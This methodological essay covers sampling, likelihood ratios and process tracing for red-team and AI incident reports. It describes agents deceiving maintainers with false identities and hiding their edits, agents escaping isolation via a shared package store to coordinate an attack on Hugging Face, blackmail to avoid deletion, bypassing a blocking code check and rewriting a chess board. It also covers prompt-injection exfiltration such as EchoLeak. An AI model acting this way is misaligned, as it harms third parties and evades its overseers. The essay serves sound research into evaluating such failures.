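To estimate the first rate, testers need a positive control, a system they already know to be vulnerable. Microsoft could have used the unrepaired version of Copilot to check that its red team would rediscover EchoLeak. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them. The second rate is harder to estimate because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. A model may also behave better when it detects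 a test, in which case results from the reference system would overstate how effective the campaign is against the real target.

### One success published from 1,000 attempts

Suppose the red team made 1,000 attempts on assistant A and published only one that succeeded. For simplicity, assume that the attempts were independent and that the two possible success rates are 1% and 0.5%. A reader who sees the published case learns only that the team had at least one success to publish. The probabilities of that are

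1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99.996%

1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99.3%

and the likelihood ratio is about 1.007. The team would almost certainly have had a case to publish either way, so the case barely distinguishes the two rates.

The same transcript supports different conclusions depending on how many attempts the team made and how many succeeded. If the team had made a single attempt and it had worked, the ratio would be 2. If the team had reported all 1,000 attempts and only one had succeeded, the ratio would be about 0.013, which favours the lower rate by roughly 77 to 1. Readers who don't know the number of attempts can't tell whether the case should make them more or less worried about assistant A.

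Selective reporting weakens the evidence less when successes are so rare that the team could easily have found none. If the success rate per attempt is either 0.01% or 0.005%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 9.5% or 4.9%. A published success therefore favors the higher rate by a factor of 1.95, close to the factor of 2 for a success on the first try.

Selection also weakens the evidence that the system can fail at all. Suppose the scoring program mistakes a harmless run for a leak once in 1,000 times. Over 1,000 attempts on a system that cannot leak, the chance of at least one false leak is 63%. If a team publishes whatever the program flags, ε is therefore 63%, and the ratio 1/ε falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. A person can raise the ratio again by reading the flagged transcript and checking whether the file arrived.

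At the first pair of rates, a campaign of 1,000 attempts that found no failures would favour the lower rate by about 150 to 1, but teams that find nothing seldom report it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how medicine handles a similar gap. Doctors report side effects spontaneously, without a known total of patients who took the drug, so regulatory guidance advises against calculating frequencies from these reports. For side effects that appear only in such reports, the preferred method is to use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit from the trials.

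A reporting rule could supply the missing total. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes one for AI developers, who may train a model several times and release the best version. They would publish the number of training runs (including discarded ones), the number that fell short of a stated standard, and an upper limit on the failure rate calculated from those two numbers. Red teams could publish the same figures for their attempts, but readers still couldn't tell from them how a team chose its case.

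### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Kaur calculates that 100,000 runs without a failure cannot even halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis if that hypothesis puts the failure rate below about 0.0014%. Kaur adds that a testing method that needed fewer runs would change this limit. Several groups have built such methods, mostly by making the failure artificially common and then correcting for it.

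Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply to correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model's single most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

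Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training to see how the training changed the probability of each next word. They reverse that change and exaggerate the reversal until failures are common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back to the trained model. One of their models had learned to write code that compares passwords safely, and 2,000 runs typically produced no failures. They estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from at most about 1,000 scored runs, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

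These methods can miss a failure that the altered model doesn't make more common. A commenter on *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* gives the example of a model that may call its user a "numbskull" or a "buffoon". If the alteration promotes only "numbskull", the estimate will leave out "buffoon", however often the original model uses it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain that estimates can also become unstable on longer runs, because the correction multiplies a ratio for every word and small differences between the models build up. Their motivating example is an agent that might delete a database, but they tested their method on text from two small models, where it estimated events as rare as one in a billion.

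Another approach extrapolates from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close each test query came to producing a harmful answer, fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extended it to predict the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the method did worse on real user prompts marked as toxic, where it underestimated the risk for all eleven models they tested. They show that this can happen when the test set lacks a rare kind of input, which also makes a clean test uninformative about that kind of input.

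The methods that alter a model require access to its internals or its word probabilities, which outsiders testing a commercial agent usually don't have. They also estimate how often a model fails by chance on inputs chosen in advance, whereas an attacker keeps looking for inputs more likely to make it fail.

For multi-step exploits, the most promising approach may be to divide the rare event into more common ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates a small probability as a product of larger conditional ones. If each step of the four-step attack on the mail assistant succeeded one time in ten, the whole attack would succeed once in 10,000 runs, and testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. They could instead test each step 200 times, starting each later step from states saved when the previous one succeeded. That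 would take 800 runs in total, with about 20 successes at each step. The saved states have to be typical of how the attack reaches that point, so a state the testers wrote by hand could give the wrong rate for every step after it.

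## How cases are chosen and when one is representative

A red team that has attacked mail assistant A 1,000 times can describe only a few of the runs in its report. Readers will assume those few are typical unless the team explains how it chose them. Political scientists have a similar problem, because they often study one or two countries closely to learn about many. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, observe that scholars choose cases mainly for practical reasons such as time, money, expertise and access. These reasons are legitimate, but a case chosen for them may not resemble the others.

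Random selection works badly for very small samples. Seawright and Gerring simulated a population whose cases had values between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. They drew 500 random samples of 1,000 cases each and 500 of five cases each. The averages of the large samples had a standard deviation of about 0.009, compared with 0.128 for the small ones. At that spread, more than one in ten five-case samples would have an average below 0.3 or above 0.7. Seawright and Gerring therefore advise researchers who can study only a handful of cases to choose them deliberately, for a stated purpose.

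### Typical, diverse, extreme, deviant and crucial cases

A typical case fits the general pattern in its population, and researchers study it to see how that pattern comes about. Among the web agents that Huang and colleagues tested, the one built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed mostly through direct injection and almost never clicked on bait in a web page, so a transcript of a direct injection would be typical of its failures. However, if the description of the general pattern omits something important, a case can fit it perfectly and still be unusual.

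Diverse cases are two or more cases that together cover the full range of some feature. For the agent that CAISI's testers hijacked, a diverse set could contain one successful run for each of the five attacker goals, from the harmless email to the ransom demand. Seawright and Gerring think diverse cases probably have a better claim to be representative than any other small sample. But a diverse set can still distort how common each kind of case is, since the ransom run would make up a fifth of the set even if that attack rarely worked.

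An extreme case lies far from the average on one measure. In Seawright and Gerring's data on democracy in 1995, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are the most extreme countries because they have the lowest possible score. For assistant A, the measure might be damage, and the extreme case would be the run in which it sent out the most files. When nobody has a definite hypothesis yet, such a case is useful for exploring what can go wrong.

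A deviant case contradicts what a general explanation predicts. CaMeL is meant to keep outside text from influencing an agent's plan, so the few attacks that still succeeded against groups of CaMeL agents were deviant cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced them to the handover of work between agents. Seawright and Gerring hope that studying a deviant case will reveal a missing factor like this one, which the researcher can add to the general explanation so that the case is no longer deviant.

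Gerring's list of nine case types includes crucial cases, which Seawright and Gerring's list of seven omits. A crucial case puts a hypothesis to an unusually decisive test. In a least-likely case, everything apart from the hypothesis suggests that the predicted result won't occur, so the hypothesis gains a lot of support if the result does occur. In a most-likely case, everything suggests that the result will occur, so its absence counts heavily against the hypothesis.

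One hypothesis is that a planted email can make mail assistants in general leak private files. EchoLeak comes close to a least-likely case for this hypothesis because Microsoft had protected Copilot with several safeguards. A most-likely case would be an assistant with no defences and access to every file. If planted emails repeatedly failed against such an assistant, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, provided the assistant could do its ordinary work, which the smallest Qwen model in Zhu and Yang's tests could not.

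All five labels describe a case's position in a population, so applying them requires knowing something about that population. *Agents of Chaos* includes five attempts that the agents mostly resisted but does not document every failed attempt, so readers can't tell which of its cases are typical.

### Why the best-defended system counts for more

A success against the best-defended system supports a broad conclusion by a short argument:

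1. An attack that gets through strong defences would also get through weaker ones.
2. This attack got through the strongest defences in the group.
3. So it would get through the defences of every system in the group.

A success against the weakest system doesn't support the same conclusion about the others. Likelihood ratios show the difference even if the first premise is only roughly true. Suppose that planted emails work either on most assistants or only on badly defended ones, and that a red team would beat the best-defended assistant with probability 60% in the first case and 5% in the second. For the weakest assistant, the probabilities are 95% and 90%. Beating the best-defended assistant then favours the broader hypothesis by 12 to 1, while beating the weakest favours it by only about 1.06 to 1.

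The first premise can fail when a system's abilities make it vulnerable. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which describes the experience of Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that larger models can often understand encoded instructions that smaller ones can't, so an attack that uses such instructions may work only on the more capable model. Microsoft's larger Phi-3 models were also generally better at following instructions, which may make a model easier to misuse.

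An attack may also depend on one product's details. The last version of EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft service on Copilot's list of permitted domains, so the same attack might fail against another company's assistant if it doesn't permit that service. EchoLeak's success still suggests that companies with fewer safeguards should expect someone to find an attack that works on their own products.

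The red team should decide which system is best defended before it sees the results. Otherwise it may call a system weak because the attack worked, and so choose the supposed least-likely case to fit the conclusion.

### Choosing cases because the attack worked

Researchers usually publish an exploit because it worked. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable, and it can make an irrelevant feature look like a cause.

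Suppose the red team wrote 900 of its 1,000 planted messages in an urgent tone and 100 in a calm one. Assistant A leaked a file in 36 of the urgent runs and four of the calm ones, so the success rate was 4% for both tones. Urgent messages make up 90% of the successes only because they make up 90% of all the messages, but someone who reads just the 40 successes may conclude that urgency makes the attack work.

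Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed that selecting cases by their outcome can change a study's conclusions. She tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time the conclusions differed from the original ones. King, Keohane and Verba's *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a widely used textbook, also warns against this practice, known as selecting on the dependent variable.

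Defenders of case studies reply that the warning applies only to some purposes. Flyvbjerg, in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), stresses that a single contrary observation can refute a universal claim. This holds even if someone went looking for the observation. Seawright and Gerring similarly argue that a single deviant case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions, as long as the case belongs to the population the claim covers.

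George and Bennett write in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005) that cases with the same outcome can show that a condition isn't necessary for that outcome. The final version of EchoLeak leaked data without anyone clicking a link, so a single success was enough for Ravia's team to prove that the attack doesn't need a click.

| Purpose | Are successful attacks enough? |
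|---|---|
| Show that a failure can happen | Yes, if the record is accurate |
| Refute the claim that a safeguard always works | Yes |
| Show that the attack doesn't need some condition | Yes, from one success without it |
| Find out what most successes have in common | Only if the cases are a fair sample of all successes |
| Estimate how often the attack works | No, because the number of failures is missing |
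| Find out what makes the attack more likely to work | No, because the failures may share the same feature |

Seawright and Gerring defend extreme cases on similar grounds. A researcher introduces bias by treating an extreme case as if it represented the population. Comparing it with the ordinary cases in the background instead increases the variation in the study.

Collier and Mahoney (1996) caution in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalise beyond their own cases. A red team that wanted only to explain assistant A's 40 leaks could still wrongly blame urgency for them. But Collier and Mahoney also find that critics sometimes disagree about the right frame of comparison. The 40 leaks are a biased sample of the 1,000 attacks on assistant A, but they are the whole population if the question is what its recorded leaks look like.

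### The criticism of anecdotes

The sharpest criticism of hand-picked cases in AI research concerns work on scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares this work with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

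Researchers studying sign language in apes wrote down the most impressive things they saw. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such a combination would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. When Terrace counted the signs and replayed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

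Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in a well-known story about GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

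One of Summerfield and colleagues' four criticisms is that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions. A control condition shows how the model behaves when the suspected cause is absent. In one study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model may have just played badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also discuss models that receive conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut down. A harmless control would tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavered just as much over dessert, its wavering over shutdown would be poor evidence that it wants to survive.

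They accept the use of anecdotes, which can show readers what a model's behaviour looks like, but ask researchers to add a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.

One argument for relying on anecdotes is that they are good enough for people who worry about the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues respond with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. One bad call can't show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. This is a good answer when the question is whether a model has a tendency to scheme. It is less relevant to a red team testing the claim that an assistant never leaks private files, because one leak refutes that claim whatever caused it.

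Another reply is that some behaviour is too complicated to arise by chance. If an agent found a user's five largest files, sent them out, deleted the originals and wrote a ransom note, even a single run would show that it could carry out such a sequence. Before accepting this argument, someone must check whether a person supplied the difficult steps, as the TaskRabbit story shows. The argument also establishes only what the agent can do. If an attacker told it to do all of this, the run would be weak evidence of what it does when left alone.

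A third objection is that AI changes too quickly for researchers to include every possible control. Summerfield and colleagues concede that quick publication is sometimes justified, but they think the field favours speed too much.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) repeats the criticism that some experiments have produced anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses. It searches public sources for real-world incidents, which don't depend on the artificial scenarios that Summerfield and colleagues criticize. But people rarely report an agent that did its work properly, so a collection of such incidents is also selected on the outcome, and the number of uneventful runs is unknown.

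### What red teams mean by "representative"

Feffer and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose their six red-teaming exercises. They searched for reports and news stories, and they say the six are not meant to reflect the full range of practice, because companies disclose too little. The exercises include tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

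Other kinds of selection had already shaped the published examples. Some testers with limited time kept attacking in one area because harmful replies were easy to get there, so the harder areas may have gone untested. The organisers then decided what to release. They published all 38,961 attacks from one exercise but withheld the details of national security work as too sensitive. Readers of the published examples therefore see mainly failures that were easy to find and safe to print, and a disclaimer about the choice of exercises doesn't correct for this.

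Bullwinkel and colleagues had far more to choose from. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. They describe five:

- getting a model to produce illegal content by writing the request on an image
- using a model to automate a telephone-style scam
- testing how a chatbot responds to users in distress
- looking for gender bias in an image generator
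- exploiting an outdated component in a video application

The paper says its five cases show how its scheme for describing an attack (who attacks which system, how, through what weakness and with what effect) fits many kinds of risk. The cases are diverse enough to serve that purpose well, but they don't show how common each kind of risk was among the 80 operations. Four concern harmful content or harm to people, and the fifth is an ordinary software flaw. None is a multi-step exploit of an agent, although the team used planted instructions (prompt injections) in a variety of operations. In one attack, which the paper describes in a single sentence, the team chained several prompt injections until an application ran a script that extracted private user data.

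In the gender-bias case, Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. For a prompt describing a secretary talking to a boss, they printed four "representative" images without the counts. "Representative" could mean that the four match the proportions among the 50, show the most common result, or illustrate the problem. If 40 of the 50 images had shown a male boss and a female secretary, four images in the right proportions would include about one exception, while four images of the most common result would include none. Printing the counts next to the images would have removed the ambiguity.

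They acknowledge that such counts are often missing. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, the team might not know how likely that prompt or a similar one is to produce another. They recommend automated testing at scale partly because it helps to estimate this likelihood.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows how to publish an extreme case together with its background. The institute was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models and two simulated networks. The agents could access the open internet, and the testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project.

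AISI describes the worst run in detail. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, though it says some other actions had a limited real-world effect. No attacker had misdirected the agent, which was trying to complete the challenge AISI had set.

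This story alone can't show whether such agents regularly deceive strangers. AISI's staff reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of them, or 8.2%. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval is 4.0% to 14.6%. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine runs must therefore have involved Mythos 5, which gives the following rates.

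| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall rate depends on how often the testers used each model. If they had used only Mythos 5, they might have seen unsanctioned actions in about 25 of the 122 runs. The worst run was unusual even for Mythos 5. Most of that model's runs had no unsanctioned actions, and AISI reports that the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

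These intervals assume independent runs, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows.

The rate also applies only to this test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. AISI's staff don't think the faulty prompts fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even with the instructions they needed. A separate rate for the correctly configured runs would be a better guide to future tests than the 8.2%. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

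The report still gives both things Summerfield and colleagues ask for, the number of runs and the circumstances. The security alert led AISI to a single run because of its outcome, which introduced bias, but staff removed much of that bias by reviewing the other runs.

### Drawing cases from 1,000 runs

A red team with a complete set of transcripts can decide how to choose its cases before reading any of the transcripts. Suppose the attack succeeded in 40 of the 1,000 runs against assistant A. In another 120 runs, the near misses, the assistant fetched the private file but didn't send it. In the remaining 840, the attack failed earlier. The team wants to know whether the leaks happen because the assistant mistakes the planted message for a request from its user.

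It starts by drawing ten of the 40 successes at random. Suppose all ten show that mistake. If a share *q* of all successes involves the mistake, the probability of finding it in ten random successes is *q*<sup>10</sup>. That probability falls to 5% when

*q* = 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.74

so the team can say with 95% confidence that at least about 74% of the successes from this kind of attack involve the mistake. For the 40 recorded successes the bound is slightly higher, because the team has already read a quarter of them. At least 31 of the 40 must involve it, at the same confidence level.

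| Successes drawn at random, all with the same mechanism | Share of all successes that have it, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |

One random success is therefore almost no evidence about the others. A single case can be representative of a feature only if there is other evidence that most cases share it. Exceptions also lower the bound quickly. If nine of the ten successes had shown the mistake, the team could claim only that it appears in at least about 61% of successes.

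If the team had instead hand-picked ten transcripts that showed the mistake, readers would know only that it occurred in at least ten of the 40 leaks, or 25%. The other 30 could all have happened for a different reason.

The team also has to name the mechanism before it draws the cases. Otherwise it could look through the ten transcripts for anything they have in common. Suppose each success has 20 noticeable features, and each feature occurs independently in 70% of successes. The chance that a particular feature appears in all ten transcripts is only 2.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 44%. The team could take its hypothesis from an earlier case, such as the first leak it found, and use the random draw to test it.

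Seawright and Gerring's warning about small random samples doesn't rule out this protocol. Their warning concerns estimating a population average from five cases, while the team is checking whether successes share one feature. They also recommend drawing cases at random within a category when its members are very similar. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* used simulations to compare nine ways of choosing cases for estimating causal effects, and random sampling was among the three that generally did best.

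Next the team draws ten near misses and ten of the other failures, so that it can see whether the mistake also occurs when nothing leaks. Suppose it finds the mistake in six of the near misses and one of the other failures. That makes 17 of the 30 transcripts, or 57%, but successes are heavily overrepresented among the 30. Scaling each group back to its real size gives

40 × 1.0 + 120 × 0.6 + 840 × 0.1 = 196

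so the assistant probably made the mistake in about 20% of all runs. In roughly 156 of those runs it leaked nothing, which suggests that the mistake isn't enough by itself and that the team should look for whatever stopped the attack. The estimate is rough. The 84 early failures in it rest on a single transcript, and the true share in that group could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The team will probably also want to include the most damaging leak. It should choose that run separately, label it as the worst of 40 successes in 1,000 runs, and leave it out of the calculation unless the random draw included it.

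## How a case can show the cause of a failure

Even if assistant A mistook the planted message for its user's request in all ten of the leaks the red team drew at random, that mistake might not have caused the leaks. An instruction in A's prompt to help everyone who writes in could have been enough to cause them by itself. To explain a particular leak, the team has to work out what evidence each possible cause would have left in the transcript, and then look for it.

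Social scientists use a method called process tracing to find the cause of an outcome within a single case. An investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what should have happened at each step of the case if each one were true, and checks the record. One case can be enough because it contains many observations. Choosing a case because the attack worked distorts an estimate of how often leaks happen more than it distorts an explanation of why a particular leak happened.

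### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, distinguished tests by how much passing them supports an explanation and how much failing them weakens it. Collier (2011) developed the scheme in *Understanding Process Tracing*. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, the person who fired the gun in a shooting must have been in town that day, but so were thousands of other people. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing it does little to weaken it. Finding a suspect with the smoking gun in his hand is strong evidence against him, but not finding him with it hardly clears him.

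Likelihood ratios show the same asymmetry. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if the evidence is there | Ratio if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 0.025 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |

Failing this hoop test divides the odds of the explanation by 40, and passing it raises them by only 65%.

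To apply the tests to assistant A, suppose an employee asked it to summarise the morning's mail, which included a planted message and an ordinary request from a supplier. The assistant then sent a private salary file to an outside address. It may have mistaken the planted message for the employee's request. It may have recognised the message as a stranger's and complied because of the line in its prompt. Or the planted message may have had no effect, and the assistant may have attached the wrong file while answering the supplier.

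| Step | Mistook the message for the user's request | Followed the line in its prompt | Attached the wrong file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opens the planted message before looking for the file | The same | May never open it |
| Reasoning | Attributes the request to the employee | Attributes the request to the sender | Refers to the supplier's request |
| Fetching | Looks for the file the planted message names | The same | Looks for the file the supplier wanted |
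| Sending | Uses the address in the planted message | The same | Uses the supplier's address |

The order in which the assistant opened the planted message and fetched the file is a hoop test for the first two explanations. If it fetched the file first, both are wrong. Opening the message first is only weak evidence for either, because an assistant summarising the morning's mail would open every message anyway.

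The address is closer to a smoking gun. If it appears only in the planted message, the assistant could hardly have used it while answering the supplier. This is strong evidence that the message caused the leak, but it doesn't distinguish the first two explanations, because both make the same prediction. Only the assistant's written reasoning can do that. A line just before the fetch, such as "the user wants this file sent out", would strongly favour the first explanation if the written reasoning reflects what drives the assistant's behaviour.

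*Model Incrimination*, a paper on finding out whether a model's alarming behaviour reflects bad intent, describes the model's written reasoning as a rich source of hypotheses but not always a faithful account of why it acted. Under the paper's protocol, investigators therefore read the reasoning first, then change the model's environment to test the explanation they got from it. They also look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation, because there is no known correct answer to check against.

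### Running the case again

Unlike a historian, an investigator who has kept assistant A's prompt, mailbox and files can restore them and run the case again with one condition changed. Here, the investigator would delete the line about helping everyone who writes in. If that line caused the leak, leaks should become much rarer. If the assistant instead mistook the message for the employee's request, they should continue at about the same rate.

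A single rerun would not settle this. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis of an autonomous agent which found that the randomness of the model's decisions fundamentally limits how well the agent's actions can be reconstructed. If the original setup leaks in 4% of reruns, then by the rule of three the team would need about 75 reruns without a leak after deleting the line to show that the rate had fallen. It could save effort by starting each rerun just after the assistant has read the message. Either way, reruns can show what makes this kind of leak more likely, but not why the original run leaked when an identical one might not have.

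*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating harmful actions by AI models, lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. Several of the explanations are supported by rerunning the tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone in 86% of runs when it faced deletion, which looked like self-preservation. The prompt had told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

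The comparison shows that the instruction caused most of the blackmail in that setting, but it doesn't explain the remaining 18% or show how the instruction had its effect. A separate study, which the post also cites, found that sentences of self-preservation reasoning made almost no difference to how often models blackmailed. Someone who had read only the transcripts could easily have taken those sentences as conclusive evidence of why the models blackmailed.

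The post also outlines a full investigation. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic check to a code library and save the change. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. The model could fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

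If the model was simply unwilling to do the work, it should have used the workaround less often as the number of errors fell, and it did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that was willing but bad at long repairs would probably show the same decline. If the model had wrongly believed that it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them alone when the investigators put the question in the third person. It never did, so the misunderstanding explanation fails a hoop test.

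The investigators then asked whether the model knew that its developer would disapprove. If it did, they expected it to try to hide its cheating. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose the narrow review after cheating than after doing the job properly. The post concludes that the laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of deliberate wrongdoing. It also warns that the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. The strength of a hoop test depends on the prediction behind it, and a model that knew it was cheating might not have tried to hide it.

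Reruns can also show that there was less to explain than the investigators thought. Thomson's tool Prism uses AI agents to alter features of a test and measure what changes. In one demonstration, it found a flaw in the built-in scoring of a test of agent misbehaviour.

Finding the cause this way requires enough saved data to rerun the case. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the message history and a snapshot of the files as the minimum, and notes that these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services. A language model could simulate the services' replies, but then any difference in the result might come from the simulation.

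### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. Its developers estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they installed software from a shared package store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the store to leave a request for help. Other agents found it, and the store became an unsanctioned message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no outside attacker had misdirected them.

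In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their account lets a reader test several explanations against the record, as in process tracing, though they don't use that term.

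One possible explanation for the attack on Hugging Face is that the agents misunderstood their task and thought it was a legitimate target. If so, they should have treated the attack as part of the job when reasoning about it. Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. Agents often wrote that it was out of scope. This explanation therefore fails a hoop test as a general account, although a search of 30 randomly chosen transcripts could easily miss something true of 5% of agents.

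Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the investigation, gives stealing the answers as their goal. But agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers themselves before the attack began, and they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them.

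The evidence for this conclusion is good but not decisive. The investigators had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding a solution or records of earlier attempts. When they had to name one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully. Theft of answers is therefore a poor explanation of the attack as a whole, but it may explain why a minority of the agents took part.

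The order of events also mattered, because a cause has to come before its effect. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. This is accurate enough to put the main events in order. At about 04:40 on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation began to climb steeply at about 06:00, rising from roughly 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%.

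### How complete the record was

Process tracing can go badly wrong if part of the record is missing. For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They suspected that most of the agents' activity was missing, and OpenAI checked and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for the board's location in the package store. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

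The investigators had thought a word that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase. The larger set showed that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

To check how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the author of each. The analyst found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, the likely author but not the action for six more, and no author for one. The researchers infer that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 94.6% to nearly 100% for the share of messages traced to an author and 86% to 97% for the share traced to an action, so the claim of "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than this sample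 alone can support.

They also drew 30 runs at random and found that in nine of them the agent had received assignments that came, directly or through others, from the coordinating agent. The confidence interval for that share is wide, from 15% to 49%, but even the lower end would mean that one agent's plans had reached well over 100 others. A hand-picked chain of assignments could have shown that such delegation happened, but not how common it was.

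Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them. But the random checks make it unlikely that a large part of the board's story is missing.

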